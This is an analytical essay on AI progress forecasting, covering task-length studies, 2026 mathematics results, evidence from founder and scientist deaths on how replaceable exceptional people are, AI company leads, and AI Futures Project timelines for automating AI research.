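Coding and mathematics tests could give a misleading picture of how AI progresses in other work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had people with experience in the relevant work rate 41 models' answers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. They collected over 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

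In a "crashing wave", a model succeeds at nearly all tasks up to a certain length and fails at nearly all longer ones. Each new model can then suddenly do a range of longer tasks that earlier models could not. Success rates on METR's coding tasks drop steeply with length in this way. In a "rising tide", success depends only weakly on length, and new models improve a little on all tasks.

Mertens and colleagues found gradual improvement across tasks of all lengths. Success rates averaged 60% and fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long. Models released in 2025 outperformed those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every length. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, leading models went from roughly 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030,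 depending on task length.

The same results imply a task-length doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. This is consistent with the gradual rise in success rates because task length has little effect on success. Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by about 0.08. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises the log-odds by about 0.35 a year, enough to offset a doubling in under three months. Whether a forecaster describes progress as slow and steady or explosive can therefore depend on whether they report success rates or task lengths.

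The study is good evidence against sudden jumps across whole occupations, but weaker evidence about a single task. An average over thousands of tasks can rise smoothly even if AI goes from useless to reliable on each one within a month, as long as the month varies from task to task. The study also included only tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Murray's *How will AI automation hit* adds that the models received all the information they needed, which often isn't true at work.

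The data end in 2025, just before the acceleration that METR measured. Mertens and colleagues call their forecast for 2030 an upper bound because progress might slow down. If METR's estimate applies even partly to office work, the forecast is no longer an upper bound.

### Mathematics in 2026

Progress looks most like a jump in mathematics. The best score on Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. AI also solved famous open problems in the same months. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had tried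 about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt each.

Steady progress could have produced the benchmark scores. Going from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months raises the log-odds by 6.65, or 0.475 a month. At that constant pace, the score would be 26% after four months, 70% after eight and 94% after twelve. The middle of the rise looks sudden because, when log-odds grow steadily, the percentage changes fastest near 50%.

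The number of open problems solved can rise even more abruptly, because these are by definition problems that human experts have failed to solve. A system can improve for years at problems with known answers without solving any open ones, then solve many soon after it surpasses the experts. Suppose all 4,000 problems were equally hard and the log-odds of solving each rose by 0.475 a month. If AI could make progress on 372 of them in October 2026, it could have done so on only three or four in December 2025.

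Part of the burst also came from timing and effort. OpenAI published hundreds of results on one day, which looks like a jump for the same reason that a delayed model release does. In September, it also published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent. The advance would look less sudden if it were plotted against effort instead of calendar time.

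The ECI supports the idea of a threshold. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its mathematics score was therefore only 4 points above its overall score, a gap equal to three to four months of progress at the recent rate. A jump on the scale of nuclear weapons would have left a far larger gap. But an unreleased model wrote the October manuscripts, and without its scores, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out a jump in that model.

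Based on public evidence, the most likely explanation is that mathematical ability, which had been rising faster since reasoning models appeared, passed the level of human experts in 2026. Other kinds of work have their own thresholds. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

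## How quickly can other people replace a key person or team?

Some people are very hard to replace, and Yudkowsky used this as evidence against gradual progress in the 2021 debate. He argued that if the most capable people have no near equals, the leading AI project may have none either, and it could be far ahead of everyone else when it builds the first AGI.

### Steve Jobs and his successor

Yudkowsky's main example was Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. By Yudkowsky's account, Jobs looked for a successor whose taste in user interfaces was 90% as good as his own, and failed even though Apple could have paid almost anything. Another successful founder had told Yudkowsky that a person able to do 80% of the founder's job would be worth $100 million. Yudkowsky himself had spent years writing essays on reasoning because he believed there were many people much like him, some with more mathematical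 talent or stamina, who needed only the right hints. He thought this effort had largely failed.

He called his explanation the Sparse World Hypothesis. In his view, a person becomes exceptional only by passing many thresholds at once, after which each skill makes the next one easier to gain. Few people, even among eight billion, therefore have abilities close to those of an exceptional person.

Yudkowsky then applied this to AI. Billions of humans share nearly the same brain design, while there will be far fewer AGI projects and their designs can differ much more. Gradualist reasoning should therefore work better for people than for AI projects. If it wrongly predicts a successor for Jobs, he saw little reason to trust its prediction of close rivals for the leading AI project.

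Christiano replied that his view makes no such prediction about Jobs. Technologies have usually improved gradually and people have always differed greatly in ability, and he expects both patterns to continue. He thinks many technologies and AI benchmarks resemble future AI more closely than the search for a chief executive does. Yudkowsky suspected hindsight, because gradualists who apply their rule to some fields and not others, by a judgment nobody can spell out, may be choosing the fields where they already know it worked.

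Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought ordinary statistics could have predicted Jobs's difficulty. Measured abilities roughly follow bell curves or somewhat heavier-tailed distributions, and very few people are near the top on several traits at once. Suppose a job needs someone in the top 0.1% on each of two traits. If the traits are unrelated, one person in a million qualifies. If their correlation is 0.5, about one in 18,000 does. With three unrelated traits, the figure is one in a billion, or about eight people in the world. Large companies and mass markets magnify the effects of small differences in ability, because a slightly better decision is worth more at a bigger firm.

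Shulman accepts Yudkowsky's observation, but his reply makes it much weaker evidence against gradualism, because anyone could have predicted the scarcity from existing data. Based on similar data on market shares and innovation, Shulman expected leading technologies to be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

Karnofsky suggested that experience matters as well as talent. He had seen that people who enter a field early, both founders and early employees, often keep an advantage over more talented people who arrive later. On this view, other people may have been as able as Jobs, but none of them had spent decades at Apple and its competitors.

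Richard Ngo questioned the example, asking whether Jobs had really searched hard for anyone other than Tim Cook, who succeeded him. Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a recent conversation. Ngo also saw no sign in the share price that Apple had suffered. Its market value had risen from about $350 billion when Jobs died in 2011 to more than $2 trillion. Yudkowsky complained that Apple no longer seemed able to send an iPhone back to its designers and ask for something importantly different. Both could be right, since Apple may have found other ways to make the profits that Jobs's taste brought in without finding anyone who shared it.

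### One exceptional person in a million

According to davidad, gradualists who think in terms of kernel-density estimation (KDE) would overestimate the chance of finding an adequate replacement for Jobs. KDE estimates a distribution by placing a bump of probability on each observation.

To see how this could happen, suppose a company measures the ability of a million people. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except that one person scores 6. To replace that person, the company searches a new pool of a million people for someone who scores above 5.4, which is 90% of 6.

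| Description of the first million | Expected number above 5.4 in the fresh pool | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.03 | 3% |
| KDE with the rule-of-thumb bandwidth, 0.067 | 1.04 | 65% |
| KDE with a bandwidth of 1 | 68 | Almost 100% |

Under the bell curve, about one person in 30 million scores above 5.4. With the rule-of-thumb bandwidth, 5.4 is nine bandwidths below the exceptional person's score of 6, so practically all of that person's bump lies above 5.4. The bump holds a millionth of the probability, so in a pool of a million it adds one expected person above 5.4, while everyone else combined adds 0.04.

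Smoothing with a bandwidth of 1 raises the standard deviation of the ordinary scores from 1 to 1.41. A score of 5.4 is then only 3.8 standard deviations above the average, so the million ordinary people account for 67 of the 68 expected candidates.

The remark is correct for the wide bandwidth, but a forecaster could easily catch this error, because the first pool contained one person above 5.4, not 68. With the narrow bandwidth, almost all of the estimate comes from the person the company is trying to replace. The company may have studied this pool because it already knew that someone exceptional was in it, as is the case for anyone who starts from Steve Jobs. If so, the forecaster should leave that person out, and the expected number falls to 0.04.

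If the company chose the first pool at random, it is fair to count the exceptional person when estimating the rate of suitable people, but a single case leaves that rate very uncertain. The gamma method for an unknown event rate, with a prior equivalent to no data, gives a 50% chance of at least one suitable person in the next million, compared with 65% from KDE.

A gradualist who simply fits a bell curve could make the opposite mistake and be too pessimistic about successors. The curve gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone in the first pool would score 6 or more. Someone did, which is evidence that the real distribution has a heavier tail and that the 3% chance of a replacement is too low.

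The answer also depends on the standard and the size of the pool. If the company accepts 80% of the exceptional score, the bell curve gives 0.8 candidates per million instead of 0.03. Among eight billion people, it gives about 270 who score above 5.4 and eight who score above 6. But most of them would be children, farmers or surgeons who had never designed a product, which was roughly Karnofsky's point. (The percentages themselves are arbitrary, because zero on this scale is merely the average person.)

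### From candidates to a waiting time

A company may not find a suitable replacement quickly, even if one exists. *Are Executives in Short Supply?* (Sauvagnat and Schivardi, 2023) models a company's search as a Poisson process, in which applications arrive at random but at a constant average rate. The rate is higher in "thick" markets, where many executives work in the same industry nearby.

If λ applications arrive each year and a share p of them are good enough, the average wait is 1/(λp) years. If one in ten is good enough, a company that gets 20 applications a year waits six months on average and has a 14% chance of still looking after a year. With five applications a year, the average wait is two years and the chance of still looking after a year is 61%.

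In the model, a company doesn't have to leave the post empty for that long. It can hire someone weaker and switch when a better candidate applies, although switching is costly. Companies where candidates are scarce therefore start with weaker replacements and change them more often, but they eventually reach the same average quality as companies elsewhere.

This conclusion assumes that good applicants never run out. For someone like Jobs, the pool may contain one equal or none. If the expected number of suitable people in the pool is m, and the search finds any particular one of them at a rate of s a year, the chance of success within t years is

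P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−m × (1 − exp(−st)))

The chance of success never rises above 1 − exp(−m), however long the search lasts, unless new people enter the pool. If s is 0.5, the company has a 39% chance of finding a given person each year. With the bell curve's 0.03 candidates, the chance of success is 1.3% in the first year and never exceeds 3.3%. With 1.04 candidates, it is 34% in the first year and 62% within five years. With 68 candidates, half of all searches succeed within about a week.

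A failed search is evidence about m, so it matters whether Ngo's doubt was justified. In the case with 1.04 expected candidates, the chance that somebody suitable exists starts at 65%. It is still about 63% after a month of unsuccessful searching, but falls to 8% after five years. The story about Jobs supports Yudkowsky only to the extent that the search was long and thorough, which nobody in the discussion could say much about.

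### What happens after a sudden death

People often resign or lose their jobs because of how well or badly things are going, so their departures are poor evidence of what they contributed. Economists therefore study unexpected or early deaths, and compare the people or companies affected with similar ones that lost nobody.

Sauvagnat and Schivardi tested their model on Italian social security records from 2005 to 2015. In the year an executive died and the three years after, the company's return on assets was about 0.8 percentage points lower, compared with an average return of 4%. The loss came almost entirely from companies in thin markets, where returns fell by 1.8 points and took four years to recover. Replacements hired there had less education and experience and were more likely to leave soon. Executives at other firms in the same thin markets also got pay rises, as one would expect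 if companies were competing for scarce executives.

The loss is smaller when an executive's departure is planned, as with retirement. Bocconi University reports a fall of 0.5 points for two years, and no similar effect when middle managers leave. These results fit the waiting-time model well. Companies replace ordinary executives, and do so faster where more candidates live nearby.

A study by Bennedsen and colleagues found that operating returns fell by about one percentage point over the four years around a chief executive's death. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) cites this alongside a finding that returns also fall by about a point when a chief executive spends more than 30 days in hospital. A sick executive usually comes back, so a loss of this size can result from disruption alone and needn't mean that good successors are rare.

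Founders are harder to replace. Becker and Hvide studied 205 Norwegian firms whose majority owner died and found no sign of recovery even four or five years later. The losses were larger than when a non-founder chief executive died. They were testing the idea that no single founder should matter very much if entrepreneurial ability is spread smoothly across people, as many economic models assume. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) used a larger sample with nearly 1,500 deaths and found that losing a founder cut sales at the larger startups by about 60% on average.

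The evidence on older companies is mixed. The 2015 study found weaker effects once a firm was more than seven years old, but Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* reports that the later data show a major setback for startups older than eight years too. Becker and Hvide cite a study of 53 deaths of senior managers at listed companies, in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Investors apparently expected some of those companies to do better under someone else. Apple in 2011 was listed and 35 years old, so the Norwegian startups are a poor guide to it.

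### Rare talent or shared experience?

Founders' deaths are weaker evidence for a sparse world than they seem, because a lasting loss doesn't require rare talent. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied American startups that lost someone from their initial team. They separated founders from early joiners, the other employees who arrived in the first year. Losing one early joiner lowered employment and revenue by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. Losing someone who joined in the second year also did some harm, but the company recovered within two or three years.

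Choi and colleagues attribute the difference between people hired in a startup's first year and those hired in its second to knowledge of how the company works, which the first team creates and keeps in their heads. It is hard to believe that the first-year hires are so much more talented. Their explanation supports Karnofsky's suggestion about early experience. An earlier version of the research, summarized in NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms*, grouped founders and early joiners together and found that losing one of them was associated with 31% lower revenue.

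Inventors provide a stronger test because most of them are not exceptional. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 Americans who died at 60 or younger. The survivors gradually fell behind similar inventors whose co-inventors had not died. Eight years after the death, they earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

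An inventor's death did not similarly affect other inventors at the same company, or people who had worked with the inventor's partners but never with the inventor. The surviving partner lost more when the two had collaborated a lot, and most of the lost patents were ones they would have produced together. The value of a partnership seemed to build up over successive projects, and Jaravel and colleagues rejected the idea that some pairs are just a good match from the start.

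Such a loss would occur even if the labor market were full of equally able inventors, because none of them would have spent years working with the survivor. The waiting time would then depend mainly on how long it takes to build a new working relationship, and little on the density of talent. Yudkowsky's inference holds only if ability itself is scarce. Most of these studies can't distinguish scarce ability from a lack of shared experience, and the ones that come closest suggest that experience matters more.

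Star scientists are the closest comparison in this literature to Jobs or von Neumann. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. The drop was 12.2% for co-authors who worked on the most similar problems. Working in the same place as the star made no clear difference.

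Close collaborators found new partners or worked more with existing ones, but this made up for only part of the loss. According to MIT News, the decline took several years to appear, and projects already under way were not affected. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the stars were an irreplaceable source of ideas for the people around them. This conclusion is closer to Yudkowsky's view, although a fall of 5% to 12% is modest for the loss of someone in the top 5% of a profession.

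### When others do the work instead

A scientific field can recover from the loss of a leading scientist even if that scientist's collaborators don't. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the narrow subfields in which 452 star scientists were working when they died. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in those subfields, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Outsiders write most of the papers, so their increase fully offset the collaborators' decline within five years.

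The newcomers mostly came from other fields and worked on the same central topics, but they drew on different earlier research. Their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and entered the field once that figure was gone.

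In this case, others replaced the output without replacing the individual. But the counts leave out the star's own papers, so the recovery doesn't show that anyone replaced those. Some of the new work had been possible all along, so part of the apparent recovery came from the removal of an obstacle rather than from replacement. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams, as in particle physics. In this respect, building the largest AI models resembles particle physics more than biomedicine.

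Multiple discoveries offer another way to estimate how replaceable a discoverer is. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Simonton analyzed 579 cases in which two or more people had made the same discovery independently. Suppose that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8. The distribution then predicts the mix of cases quite well:

| Independent discoverers | Cases in Simonton's list | Poisson prediction |
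|---|---|---|
| Two | 449 | 435 |
| Three | 104 | 116 |
| Four | 18 | 23 |
| Five or more | 8 | 4 |

In Simonton's model, multiple discoveries result from chance and many attempts, although people often cite them as proof that discoveries are inevitable once the time is ripe. If an average of 0.8 people make each discovery that is within reach, nobody makes 45% of these discoveries, one person makes 36%, and two or more people make the remaining 19%. If one discoverer had never lived, the chance that somebody else would have made the same discovery is 1 − exp(−0.8), or 55%.

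That is probably too low for discoveries that many people were pursuing, because publication stops the others before they finish. It may be much too high for the most original ones. A discovery that only one person could have made never appears in a list of multiples, so Simonton's data are compatible with any number of such discoveries and can't refute the Sparse World Hypothesis.

The Poisson distribution also assumes that the discoverers don't influence one another. In the 1970s, researchers at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and Whitfield Diffie with Martin Hellman each found ways for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear. Diffie hadn't read Merkle's solution, but he kept working on the problem because he knew Merkle thought it could be solved. GCHQ kept its version secret, so the public couldn't have used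 it if the others had failed.

### How far ahead is the leading AI company?

Yudkowsky's argument was ultimately about AI projects, and how long a project stays ahead of its rivals is now easier to measure than Jobs's talent. No other company clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months.

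More recent leads have been shorter. On the ECI, Google took the record from OpenAI after 42 days in November 2025, and Anthropic took it from OpenAI after 47 days in June 2026. The two highest scores in November 2026 belonged to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These leads are at the short end of the range Shulman expected, which was months to years. Someone who thought AI projects were even sparser than people would have predicted longer ones.

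Yudkowsky's test for a close rival, being "90% as good" as the leader, is misleading when AI improves quickly. Tadepalli estimates that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a rival six weeks behind the leader can complete tasks 80% as long, and it would have to be within 20 days to reach 90%. A company could therefore fail the test and still match the leader's current model before the leader had done much with it.

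AI companies are probably easier to match than people because much of what they know can spread to competitors. Engineers change employers, researchers publish methods, and anyone can study how a released model behaves. Steve Jobs could not have passed on his taste in any of these ways. This is a good reason to doubt the analogy, even if Yudkowsky was right about Jobs.

Release dates leave out unreleased models, however, and a company that stopped releasing its best models would give its rivals less to learn from. A short lead may also matter more later. The table uses the simple feedback equation, with growth of 0.5 a year today, and assumes that a rival follows the leader's path exactly 42 days behind.

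| Leader's level of AI technology | Rival's level if growth stays exponential (b = 0) | Rival's level if growth accelerates (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 94% of the leader's | 94% of the leader's |
| 100 | 94% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 7% |

The lead stays at six weeks, but as growth accelerates, the rival falls from near parity to a small fraction of the leader's level. Close competition in 2026 is therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that leading projects lack near rivals, but it doesn't settle whether they would still have close rivals during a fast takeoff. The rival would reach each level six weeks after the leader unless something, such as action by the leader, prevented it.

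## When could AI replace a research team, and how far does the model decide the answer?

Replacing a founder or a star scientist with another person can take years, and sometimes no one fully fills the role. AI might eventually replace such people and their whole teams. The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of when this could happen, and revised them in April, August and November 2026.

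### Choices that no company has to make

The project defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI that a leading AI company, if it had to choose, would keep rather than its human software engineers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as one it would keep rather than the best human researchers. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

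Real companies can have both people and AI, so AI could pass these tests without anyone losing a job. Suppose a research team makes 1 unit of progress a month without AI, AI makes 1.1 units without the team, and together they make 3. The AI is an SAR, yet dismissing the team would cut progress by 63%. Conversely, if AI doubles each engineer's output and a company needs no more software than before, the company could dismiss half its engineers long before AI becomes an AC. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone reached in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

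The forecasts also leave out politics. Since August, the project has made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or an agreed pause could delay an SAR without proving the forecasters wrong.

### A hazard model for one job

A forecast of actual job losses needs information about the job and the employer. One open-source model runs on a website where white-collar workers describe the structure of their tasks, their field, their seniority and their organization. The model then takes METR's trend in time horizons (the length of task AI can complete) and slows it down for work that is less like software.

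A worker's hazard rate, the yearly chance of losing the job, starts to rise once AI can do about half of the worker's tasks. The model then delays this rise by the time the employer is likely to take to adopt AI. The worker can also lose the job sooner, if colleagues who use AI take over those tasks.

As a simplified example, suppose that AI's time horizon must double three more times to cover half of a job, that the employer then takes a year to adopt the AI, and that the hazard rate for losing the job is 0.4 a year from then on. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the hazard begins after two years, and the chance of losing the job within four years is 55%. If it doubles every seven months, the hazard begins after two and three-quarter years, and the chance is 39%.

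In the creator's examples, a junior developer loses the job within about a year and a half, a mid-level accountant in three to five years, and a management consultant with long-standing clients after more than seven. The weights behind these figures are assumptions that users can change, not estimates from records of job losses. The model is most useful for showing which assumption a worker's sense of security depends on.

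### New data in April, a new method in August

In April, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for an AC about a year and a half earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The reasons were mostly new data. METR had released a revised version of its time-horizon measurements, and new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an AC needed, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

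A rough calculation suggests that the doubling time mattered more. Suppose AI starts with a time horizon of one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the bar to one year saves another six months. (The project's own dates are earlier because its model expects doublings to speed up.)

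The August update changed the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added a second way to set the date, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is the uplift and U − 1 doubles every d months, then

months to AC = d × log₂((U at AC − 1) / (U now − 1))

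Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. In the table, only one of these estimates changes at a time.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
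| Current uplift of only 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The forecast now depends little on how much uplift an AC requires. In the project's 2025 forecast, the range for the required time horizon covered 14 doublings, which would take almost five years at four months each. The largest uncertainty now is how much AI already helps. The figure of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

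The forecasters based the doubling time of 3.5 months on Anthropic's surveys of its employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. U − 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters used a longer doubling time because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Employees may well exaggerate their uplift. If they always exaggerate U − 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of current uplift is too high and the forecast date is too early.

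A third method used revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an AC. The method's weakness is that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

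Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave nearly the same dates, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that it may have favored its existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs for the full one. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

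### The November forecasts

In November, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecast dates again. METR's main estimates were that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from these that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. By the same calculation, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup would mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4.

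Before this, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group and had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of the contributors thought that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They reached these views partly by comparing several methods:

| Method | Assumption about acceleration | SAR arrives |
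|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | Automation speeds up research further | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | The recent fast pace continues but does not increase | July or September 2027 |
| Research speedup per ECI point | Each point adds more than the last, and this effect grows steadily | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | No further speedup from automation | Late 2027 |
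| A simple model by Tom Davidson | AI improves its own software ever faster | Sometime in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | No further speedup from automation | Mid-2028 |

The choice of method therefore moves the date by about 16 months. Three of the methods leave out further speedup from automation and still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the early dates don't require an intelligence explosion. But they depend on recent progress at Anthropic, and if METR overestimated the acceleration or Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be too early.

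Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. The earliest date, in February, comes from keeping only the rare model runs that match that speedup. This update is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its constants were uncertain, but such a surprise is also evidence that the structure is wrong.

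Suppose the model gave this speedup a 4% chance, and someone in August was 90% confident in the model but thought the alternatives together gave the speedup a 40% chance. After seeing the speedup, they should have been only 47% confident in the model. Some alternatives would predict an even earlier SAR, while in others AI's help arrives early and then levels off. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of their model's error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because this implies slower growth than most of the other runs had.

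In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that much of this update should have happened months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing fast internal progress.

### One slow skill

The AI Futures Model treats research taste, the skill of choosing and judging experiments, as a single quantity. Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) splits part of it into "transfer" and "validity". In Bodkin's model, AI agents first run small experiments and pick the best result. Transfer is the share of the gain that remains when they repeat the experiment at full scale. Validity is how far an improvement in the measured score reflects what the researchers wanted, such as a better model or a new idea.

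AI can practice judging transfer, because a full-scale run shows whether a small-scale prediction was right. Judging validity is harder to learn, because no score can show that the scores are misleading, and researchers may need to see how a system performs in real use. Bodkin therefore assumes that AI's judgment of transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the AI Futures Model, while its judgment of validity improves by only 0.5.

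With these assumptions, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. Measured from November 2026, the wait grows from 7 months to 27 when this one skill improves six times more slowly. The wait grows less than sixfold because the other improvements keep speeding up research.

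That number moves the date by 20 months, more than the spread of SAR dates in the table above, and Bodkin supports it by argument rather than measurement. Existing tests don't help much to settle it. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks Bodkin expects AI to learn fast.

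### The case for later dates

Some forecasters expect a much longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making much better use of a fixed stock of chips and data, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks that current weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people, would fade quickly once AI did all the research.

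Erdil's figures concern different milestones, but a constant 5% chance each year fits them, giving 14% within three years and 50% by 2040. This constant chance is the flat hazard rate of the single-jump model, although Erdil doesn't argue for a random jump. Matching Kokotajlo's figure requires an annual chance of more than 20%.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the question into three links: more capable AI has to supply more research labor, that labor has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, and the third a bit stronger. His view of the second has changed only slightly, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only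 moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the size of the first link. Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. In a model by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of this computing power would by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind has recently caught up on public benchmarks, which would be surprising if AI's help with research were already giving its rivals a decisive advantage.

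He then applies a test much like the definitions of AC and SAR. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's figures, making everyone *s* times as fast is worth a team about *s*² times as large, because people who work in parallel duplicate some effort. Giving up 40% of a team therefore corresponds to making each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

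This is good evidence that companies are still far from an AC, which would be worth giving up every engineer for. But it doesn't fully explain METR's result, because dividing a twofold acceleration by 1.24 leaves 1.6, still far above 1.12. The two findings are consistent if the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range, if something else contributed a lot, or if AI helps Anthropic's researchers much more than OpenAI's. Tadepalli himself expects AI's contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

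Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions the time horizons themselves. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives the best public model of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam compares this with data on AI's performance in actual work inside OpenAI and Google, which suggest time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing the same models narrows the gap, but it is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

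Part of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If one real task in five is impossible as written, no AI can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds a much smaller gap. It estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen work at AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this difference isn't growing quickly. But it puts time horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on tasks that are cheap and easy to check. A single model's time horizon can therefore vary 40-fold or more with the type of task, and an SAR would have to handle the messy tasks too.

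### How earlier forecasts did

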